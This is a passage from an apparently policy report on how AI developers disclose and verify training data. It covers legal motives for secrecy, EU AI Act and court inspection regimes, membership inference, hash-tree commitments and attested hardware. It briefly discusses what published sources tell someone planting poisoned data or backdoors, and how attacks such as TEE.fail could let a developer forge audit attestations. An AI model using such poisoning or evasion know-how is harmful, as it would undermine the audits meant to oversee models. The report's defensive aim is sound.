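Vague admissions carry much less risk. Google states in its California disclosure that its datasets may include copyrighted material, as Shen and colleagues report, but an author cannot tell from this whether Google used her book. Open Future adds that openness can shift scrutiny onto the developers who practise it, while a developer that names nothing gives potential plaintiffs less evidence.

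Secrecy about training data at companies that give their models away also suggests that competition isn't the only motive. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their flagship models, which rivals can study and adapt. Yet in the 2025 index, each disclosed only the amount of its training data, not the languages or subjects it covered. A company that shares its finished model with competitors seems unlikely to fear them much. But it might still want to protect its methods for building the next one, so this evidence isn't decisive.

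Developers probably keep exact mixtures, self-built filters and post-training data secret because of competition, and the origin of books, news articles and images secret more because they fear lawsuits. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor keeps information from competitors, but a court may still order the developer to hand it to someone who sues. Developers may therefore resist even a confidential inspection of their sources. They would have less reason to resist if more courts agreed that training on lawfully acquired books is legal, since a company that had bought its books could then safely say so.

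### How openness about data has changed

The Transparency Index is the best record of what companies disclose. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Wan and colleagues found that data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Companies averaged 31 percent on how they acquired their data and 15 percent on its basic properties, such as size and languages. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of those properties. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers averaged 20 percent for data.

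These figures aren't strictly comparable, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025 and the researchers made several others stricter. But the companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The 2025 edition covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the European Union required public summaries, so it can't show whether the law has since reversed the decline.

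IBM scored 100 percent on both data categories, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits discourage disclosure but conclude from this range that how much a company discloses is in large part its own choice.

### What published sources tell someone planting data

An attacker who wants to plant text in a future model's training data has to guess what its developer will collect. The attacker can guess much of this without inside information, because nearly every developer is known to use Common Crawl and the largest public websites, and crawlers are known to visit ordinary pages too. The guess may not need to be very accurate, since about 250 documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A public summary that names Common Crawl or lists the largest domains therefore gives the attacker little help.

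A summary also describes data that the developer has already collected, so an attacker can't use it to change that data. The attacker can only use the summary to predict what the next model will train on, which is some help because developers tend to reuse sources.

More exact details would help attackers more. The exact mixture could point them to a small collection that the developer repeats many times and that outsiders can edit. Precise filtering rules could help them write text that the filter will accept. Outside readers seldom need either, and a general description of the mixture and filters reveals much less.

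Publishing source names also helps defenders. If somebody discovers tampering in a public dataset, customers can check whether the developer of their model used it. People who run a listed source know it may be a target and can watch for suspicious changes. Researchers have measured how many planted documents an attack needs, but apparently not how much a published list would help the attacker. For well-known sources, disclosure seems to help defenders more than attackers.

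### Dangerous datasets and removed material

Naming a dataset that contains illegal or dangerous material could send people to look for it. The LAION-5B index was public, so anyone with a copy could learn from the study that it contained images of child abuse. But the number of such images doesn't reveal which of the five billion entries to open, and without the study the index might have stayed online unchanged. The sensible order is to tell the dataset's owner and the authorities first, and publish its name after they have had a chance to remove the material.

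Developers would reveal very little to attackers by disclosing which subjects their safety filters removed from the training data and how much they removed. For example, a developer might state that it removed documents about how viruses become more contagious. Someone who wants that knowledge already knows the subject is dangerous, and can find the gap by questioning the model.

A list of the dangerous documents removed from the training data would give attackers a reading list chosen by someone who knew what to look for. Releasing a very accurate classifier could also be risky, because attackers could use it to search for dangerous text. A detailed list of technical terms would be less risky, but not harmless. An expert would learn nothing from it, but a novice might learn what to search for.

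Developers could reasonably disclose their exact safety filters and the documents they removed only to auditors, since outsiders can still test a filter's effects on the finished model.

### Personal information

Describing training data rarely exposes anyone's personal information. A statement that the data includes messages from a health forum doesn't identify the people who wrote them, and it may alert them to rights they want to use. Open Future points out that European privacy law gives people rights to see and erase personal data a company holds about them, and that they can hardly use these rights if they don't know the company has their data.

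Releasing the training files can do harm, and how much depends on what was already public. Anyone can find many of the web pages in a dataset with a search engine, but the released copy preserves pages that their authors later deleted and makes it easier to gather scattered facts about one person. Once other people have downloaded the copy, the developer can't recall it. Releasing private conversations would expose the most, because an attacker starts with almost none of them. Removing names may not hide people's identities, because people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses.

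Membership queries can reveal private facts too. If a dataset comes from a support group for people with a particular illness, confirming that it contains someone's messages reveals that the person took part in the group. Developers could restrict answers to people who prove that the data is theirs. Published books raise little privacy concern, and the Anthropic settlement's website already lets people look up which books the settlement covers.

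Open data also lets outsiders trace a model's faults to their source. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced unwanted behaviour in an Olmo model to individual post-training examples and tested ways to correct it. Public files made this easy, but an auditor with confidential access could do similar work without making private conversations public.

### The types of information compared

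The table rates how much each group would gain if a developer published the information. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above and what the bias and safety audits needed.

| Information | Value to oversight | Value to a competitor | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of well-known public datasets | High: anyone can inspect the data | Low: rivals already know and use them | Low: attackers can guess them |
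| Names of unusual sources | Medium: they point auditors to particular risks | Medium: high if the rival can obtain the data, low if it can't | Medium if outsiders can edit the source, otherwise low |
| List of crawled domains | Medium: it shows which sites dominate and helps their owners | Low for large sites, medium for a long list of small ones | Low for large sites, somewhat higher for small ones |
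| Data mixture in broad ranges | High: it shows what the model mostly learned from | Low: rivals can estimate as much from their own trials | Low: it doesn't single out small sources |
| Exact data mixture | Medium: it adds precision that few readers need | Medium to high while current: it saves experiments but may not suit other data | Medium: it can reveal small sources that the developer repeats |
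| Purpose of filters and amounts removed | High: it shows what to test for | Low: most developers filter for similar things | Low: the subjects are easy to guess |
| Exact filtering rules | High: they can explain why a group's text is missing | High if the developer built them, low if they are public | High: they could help planted text pass or help people find dangerous text |
| Vendor names and contract terms | Medium: they help to check consent, licences and pay | Medium for names, high for prices | Low: they rarely give access to the data |
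| Names of models that wrote synthetic data | High: auditors can test those models for bad traits | Low to medium: they reveal part of the method | Low: they don't help anyone plant text |
| Post-training files | High: a few hundred bad examples can matter | High: rivals could train on them immediately | High if they contain private conversations or dangerous answers |

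## Inspecting and verifying training data without publishing it

A developer can show its exact filtering rules and post-training files to an auditor who must keep them secret, without giving them to rivals or attackers. The auditor then needs a way to check whether the developer used those files.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act already requires a confidential file in addition to the public summary. Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and how many data points there are. It must also describe how the developer looks for unsuitable sources and, where applicable, identifiable biases.

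This file should contain information the public never sees. The Commission's template for public summaries leaves out any data selection meant to make a model more capable, whereas the annex covers filtering in general. The developer must also explain its key design choices, which is part of what Orr wanted from dataset documentation. However, the annex doesn't mention the data mixture, and developers can adjust the level of detail to the model's size and risk. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the August 2027 deadline for older models also applies to this file.

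The FDA reviews a drug's file before the drug can be sold, but the AI Office sees a model's file only if it requests it, and the model may already have been on sale for a year. A developer also can't document what its data vendors never told it, and the EU AI Act has no equivalent of the drug master file, which lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the FDA.

Besides the file, the Commission can request "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether a developer complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a copy of the amended text. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks.

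*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it during such an evaluation, up to all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at.

Training data isn't on that list, though. Article 74 expressly gives national authorities the datasets behind high-risk systems, so a developer could argue that legislators deliberately left datasets out of Article 92. The Commission probably has a better case under Article 91. To check whether a public summary is accurate, the Commission needs something to compare it with, and a random sample or the results of a search could well be "additional information" that it needs. A developer that disagreed could challenge this in court.

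Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what information officials may request and what they may do with it. They must request only what is strictly necessary, keep trade secrets and CBI confidential, secure the information against intruders and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions, taken from the Trade Secrets Directive, for cases such as revealing misconduct in the public interest. Deletion reduces the damage a leak could do, but it also means that anyone investigating a backdoor years later would depend on the developer's own copy of the data.

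Independent experts have the same duty of confidentiality. Before appointing one, the Commission looks at the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object. If the Commission later moves towards a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and experts can read the file, including secrets that belong to other companies. For example, if the file contains a data vendor's contracts, the developer's named outside lawyers could normally read them in full, perhaps only at the Commission's offices, but its own employees would get a redacted copy. If the Commission asks, the vendor must justify each redaction, or the Commission may treat the passage as not confidential.

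That rule applies only to the Commission's own proceedings. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems by claiming that basic functions are proprietary. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, propose that an authority judge such claims whenever a company uses them to withhold information the act requires. The company would have to substantiate its claim, and the authority would record its reasons so that a court could review them.

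Margoni and King draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which an Austrian woman was refused a cheap mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company can't defeat a person's right to an explanation just by invoking trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests. Margoni and King acknowledge that this was a privacy case. Privacy law gives individuals a right of access, but Article 53 gives authors no such right against developers, so extending the ruling to training data is a proposal and not yet the law.

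Inspecting training data would also take staff. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit in July. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

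Those 71 people have to enforce much more than the rules on training data. Cybersecurity experts may be good at looking for planted documents, but a bias audit needs linguists and statisticians. The office has also had trouble competing for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British government's AI institute started with, and found that at least two employees had moved to the institute within a year.

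An open letter to European leaders complains that the act's most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until the EU can do so, tips from insiders may matter more than inspections. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model whether its developer reported annotators' pay truthfully, so the first sign of a false statement may be a complaint from a data worker or vendor. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool for such complaints.

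### Opposing experts in a locked room

American copyright suits have probably opened more private training data to outsiders than any regulator has. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The judge signs a protective order that restricts the most sensitive material to the other side's outside lawyers and hired experts, so an author who sues normally can't look at the data herself. The developer usually learns the experts' names in advance and can object, for instance if one of them also advises a competitor.

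The two sides then agree on how the inspection will work. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed on terms with a group of authors that included Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman. OpenAI would put the data on a computer without an internet connection, in a secure room at its San Francisco office. The authors' lawyers and experts would sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy the data.

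After the inspection, the experts write reports and answer questions under oath. The developer's experts know the same files and can challenge the findings. This is slow and expensive, but unlike in an ordinary audit, each side pays someone to find the other's mistakes.

The inspectors still depend on the developer's equipment. In the suit brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the results stored on one of the machines, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so it could not be used to show where the articles had gone. The lawyers saw no reason to think the erasure was deliberate,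 and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. Inspectors' results would be safer on a machine that neither side can alter alone.

Judges also decide which parts of the evidence the public may read. In January 2025 Meta asked a court to keep secret some passages about its use of LibGen, a library of pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to keep useful information from competitors. Developers often have both motives, and a judge who has read the documents can tell them apart much better than an outsider can.

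Court inspection serves only people with a legal claim and enough money to pursue it. Their experts look for particular books or articles and don't measure how much of the data is in a given dialect or check it for backdoors. If the parties settle, most of what the experts found may never become public.

### Researchers vetted by a public authority

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, lets researchers get access to platforms' data without suing. It covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube and TikTok. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

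1. The platform publishes an overview of the data it holds, so that researchers know what they can ask for.
2. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a digital services coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data safe. She must also need the data to study a systemic risk, such as harm to children's health or to elections.
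3. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland, assesses the application and decides on safeguards. It may allow her to analyse sensitive data only inside a secure computing environment. It has up to 80 working days to decide.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, trade secrets included. An objecting platform must propose another way to provide what the study needs.
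5. The coordinator rules on the objection. The researcher later publishes her results free of charge.

The fourth step is the most useful to copy. A developer that refused to release a random sample because it would reveal the data mixture would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the researcher count dialect documents on the developer's own computers. The fifth step prevents the developer from judging whether its own alternative is good enough.

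A separate provision of Article 40 covers researchers' access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing this access, which suggests that platforms won't always cooperate.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI has duties for that service. But Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, notes that the act doesn't regulate how companies build or train models. A researcher who asked for ChatGPT's training data would have to argue that she needs it to study a risk of the service, and OpenAI would presumably contest that. Adding an equivalent of the Digital Services Act's Article 40 to the AI Act would be clearer.

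### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers voluntarily gave outside assessors inside access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

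OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the training data, because developers such as xAI also restrict it internally. METR's staff could have the same access as a typical Anthropic engineer and still never open most of the pre-training data. At OpenAI, assessors can examine training data only if their agreed scope covers it. All four organisations mainly study models' behaviour and internal workings, so they are more likely to look for the cause of a strange behaviour than to check the data for pirated books or a missing dialect.

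The comparison with bank examiners is generous to the companies, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't remove her. Assessors who are there by agreement know that a harsh report could make the next agreement harder to get. Their advantages over the AI Office are that they already have the technical skills and are on site while the developer is still making decisions about data. A regulator could use both advantages by giving assessors a legal right of access that explicitly covers training data and that the developer can't end.

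### A subpoena for rightsholders

The TRAIN Act, the American bill on subpoenas for training records, would give copyright owners a cheaper way than a full lawsuit to find out whether a developer had used their work. An author would give the clerk of a federal court a sworn statement that she believed the developer had used her work, and the clerk would issue the subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies of her works from the training data, or records sufficient to identify them with certainty, which would in effect answer a membership query.

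If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. Keeping poor records therefore wouldn't protect a developer. Courts could penalise people who used the subpoenas in bad faith, which should discourage rivals from requesting them just to gather information.

Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill with support from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the House of Representatives in January 2026. It hasn't become law, and only weeks remain before it lapses.

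### Guessing from the model's behaviour

All of these arrangements depend on the developer handing over the right files. An outsider who doubts this can try membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on. The simplest test measures how high these probabilities are for a given text. Better tests compare them with the probabilities from other models that were not trained on the text, because some writing is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it.

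Researchers usually score membership inference tests on pairs of texts, one from the training data and one from outside it, by counting how often the test ranks the training text higher. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) evaluated several popular tests on open models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than random guessing.

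Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, with and without particular texts, to measure how much difference a text makes. Under realistic training conditions, when the test compared a text used in training with one that wasn't, it ranked fewer than 70 percent of pairs correctly. An outsider couldn't afford to do this for a leading commercial model.

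The tests are weak because a model is usually trained on each document only a few times, among trillions of words, and many documents resemble each other. A model trained on a hundred descriptions of daisies will predict a botanist's description of a common daisy well, even if hers was not among them.

A weak test adds little to what an author already suspects. Suppose a test flags 20 percent of the texts that were in the training data and 10 percent of those that weren't. If the author first thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer had used her book, a flag would raise her estimate to about 67 percent. That might justify a subpoena but would prove little in court.

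In practice she wouldn't know the 10 percent figure. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that nobody can measure the rate of false alarms, since this would require a copy of the same model trained without the text. Some researchers have instead used newer texts, which the model can't have seen. But then a test can score well by picking out texts that mention recent events, whether or not it can detect what the model was trained on.

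Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random strings instead. The author generates a thousand random strings, publishes one with her work and keeps the other 999 private. A model that had not trained on the published string would have only about a one in a thousand chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. But training on such a string may have little detectable effect. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sentences into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even when long sequences were repeated 1,000 times, the test correctly distinguished an inserted sequence from one left out in only about 75 percent of pairs. Developers also routinely remove repeated text, so many traps would disappear before training.

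Tests of whether a model trained on particular text work better on large collections than on single documents, because they can combine many weak signals. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) identified which parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, a model had trained on, with no false positives in its experiments. The method needs similar text that the model definitely hasn't seen. A newspaper may have unpublished drafts it can use, but a regulator checking a web crawl would struggle to find anything comparable.

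The Commission can demand a model's parameters and compute the exact probabilities the model assigns to text, which companies often hide from their customers. It could then check whether a sample the developer handed over was in the training data by comparing the sample's probabilities with those of text that wasn't. This wouldn't reveal any training data the developer had left out of the sample.

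### Fixing the dataset in advance

A developer that expects an inspection could delete embarrassing files first. It can't do this unnoticed if it has already made a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them.

The code comes from a hash function, which turns any file into a fingerprint of, typically, 32 bytes. Changing one comma changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or find two files that share one. For a dataset with four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer builds a hash tree in three steps:

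Hashing each of four documents gives the hashes a, b, c and d. Hashing the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) then gives e and f, and hashing the pair (e, f) gives the root.

The developer files the root with a regulator or publishes it. To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer shows the inspector C and the fingerprints d and e. The inspector hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result matches the root, C was in the dataset. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of A, B or D.

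Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents but adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Thirty doublings give 1,073,741,824, so for a billion documents:

> 30 fingerprints × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

A proof that one document is among a billion takes up about one kilobyte. The fingerprints of all the documents take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The developer should add a secret random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash a web page and check whether the result appears in someone's proof, which would reveal that the page was in the training data.

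Commitments would make random sampling much more trustworthy. The developer first files the root and the number of documents, and the auditor then chooses which numbered documents to see, so the developer can no longer swap a bad document for a good one. The proofs for the 18,800 documents that an auditor needed to measure a dialect would total about 18 megabytes. EFSA's advance register of food studies works in a similar way.

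A developer can also use a commitment to prove that a document is absent, if it sorts the fingerprints in numerical order before building the tree. It then reveals the two adjacent fingerprints that the missing one would fall between. This proof rules out only exact copies. Adding one space to a novel gives it a completely different fingerprint, so a truthful proof of absence could mislead the novelist into thinking the book wasn't in the training data.

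The more serious limit is that the tree doesn't show what the model was trained on. A developer can commit to a billion legitimate documents, train on those plus ten million pirated books, and still pass every check. The root proves only what was in the list, so someone still has to establish that the model was trained on that list and nothing else.

### Proving what went into a training run

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince someone else which data produced a given set of parameters. In the method they propose, the developer commits to the data, the order in which it was used and the training code, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks that each result is close to the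 copy the developer saved at the end of the interval.

Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the two copies won't match exactly, which leaves some room for cheating. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation. A model is unusually good at predicting the text it trained on most recently. If a saved copy isn't unusually good at predicting the documents it supposedly trained on just before it was saved, it probably didn't train on them.

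Repeating part of a training run costs about the same fraction of the original bill. Repeating 1 percent would cost about $27,500 for Ai2's Olmo 3 model, which took about $2.75 million of computing, and $5 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. The inspector would need access to the same kind of machines and would have to see the data. The experiments used language models far smaller than today's commercial ones. Because the check covers only part of the run, it could miss a few hundred planted documents in an interval that nobody repeats.

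Zero-knowledge proofs would, in theory, let an inspector verify the whole run without seeing any data. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out every step correctly on the data the developer committed to. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check. But producing it took about 15 minutes per training step of just 16 images. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Olmo 3 has 3,200 times as many parameters and processes far more data per step, so even a thousandfold improvement wouldn't make the method practical at that size.

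Attested hardware is much faster, but it requires trust in the chip. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip measures the program, and signs a statement of what it ran with a key that the manufacturer built in. An audit could use this in four steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program, for example one that counts dialect documents.
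2. The developer loads the program and its encrypted data into the sealed area.
3. The program checks the data against the root that the developer filed earlier, does the count and releases only the total.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the total to that program and that root.

The auditor gets a figure without reading any documents, and the developer can confirm beforehand that the program reveals nothing else. The same chips could sign a record of a whole training run, listing the training data and the resulting parameters. If the developer started from an older model, that model would need a signed record too.

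The sealed mode seems to slow models only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran language models with up to 70 billion parameters on an H100 and found that the sealed mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent, and large models hardly at all. Those tests measured models answering questions on one chip. Training a leading model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and encrypting all that traffic could slow training considerably more.

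The chips' security can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from sealed areas in Intel and AMD processors through a device attached to the memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With the keys, the researchers could forge statements, including ones that Nvidia's system relies on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a minor worry for a customer renting a computer from a cloud company. But a developer that wants to deceive an auditor has physical access to its own machines. Attested audits would be safer in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

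For now, a regulator could sensibly require a commitment from every large developer, since it costs them almost nothing, and use partial retraining only when it suspects a developer is lying. The sealed chips can already protect an honest developer's secrets during an audit, but they aren't yet good enough to catch a developer determined to cheat.

### Leaks, capture and trust

Developers reasonably worry that a regulator will leak their secrets. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and taken documents about the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the documents appeared online the next month, including correspondence the hackers had altered in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Neither drug companies nor Europe abandoned confidential filing after the theft. But a store of several developers' complete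 training data would be a more attractive target, and a leak would also expose private conversations.

Trade secrets are best protected when the regulator holds as little as possible. It can keep the roots, the documentation and its findings, and leave the training data on the developer's premises, as the courts do. This fits the AI Act's rule that officials may request only what is strictly necessary. Inspectors then depend more on the developer's machines, but they can bring their own software and check the files against the roots.

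Capture is harder to prevent, because it doesn't require anyone to break a rule. AI developers would like to hire most of the people who can audit training data. The Commission checks experts' contracts from about the past year, but not the jobs they hope to get next. Its rules are stricter for outside lawyers and experts who read the file, who must report if they join the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. A similar rule for evaluators would be reasonable, though a strict ban on such jobs would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Using several independent teams, as OpenAI has agreed to do, helps only if they examine the same thing.

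An unskilled inspector can do as much damage as a captured one, because someone who doesn't know what to look for will report in good faith that she found nothing. The AI Office can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, which is probably quicker than hiring them. But the Office still needs employees who can tell whether the experts asked the right questions.

The public can't check the auditor's findings itself, and "the auditor found no serious problems" deserves little trust, especially if the developer could redact the report. The auditor can earn more trust without revealing trade secrets by publishing the questions it asked, its level of access, its sample size and margin of error, and how many passages the developer removed and on what grounds. If the developer has filed a root and must keep the data, the regulator can later send in a second team, chosen by the developer's critics,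 to repeat the count on exactly the same files.
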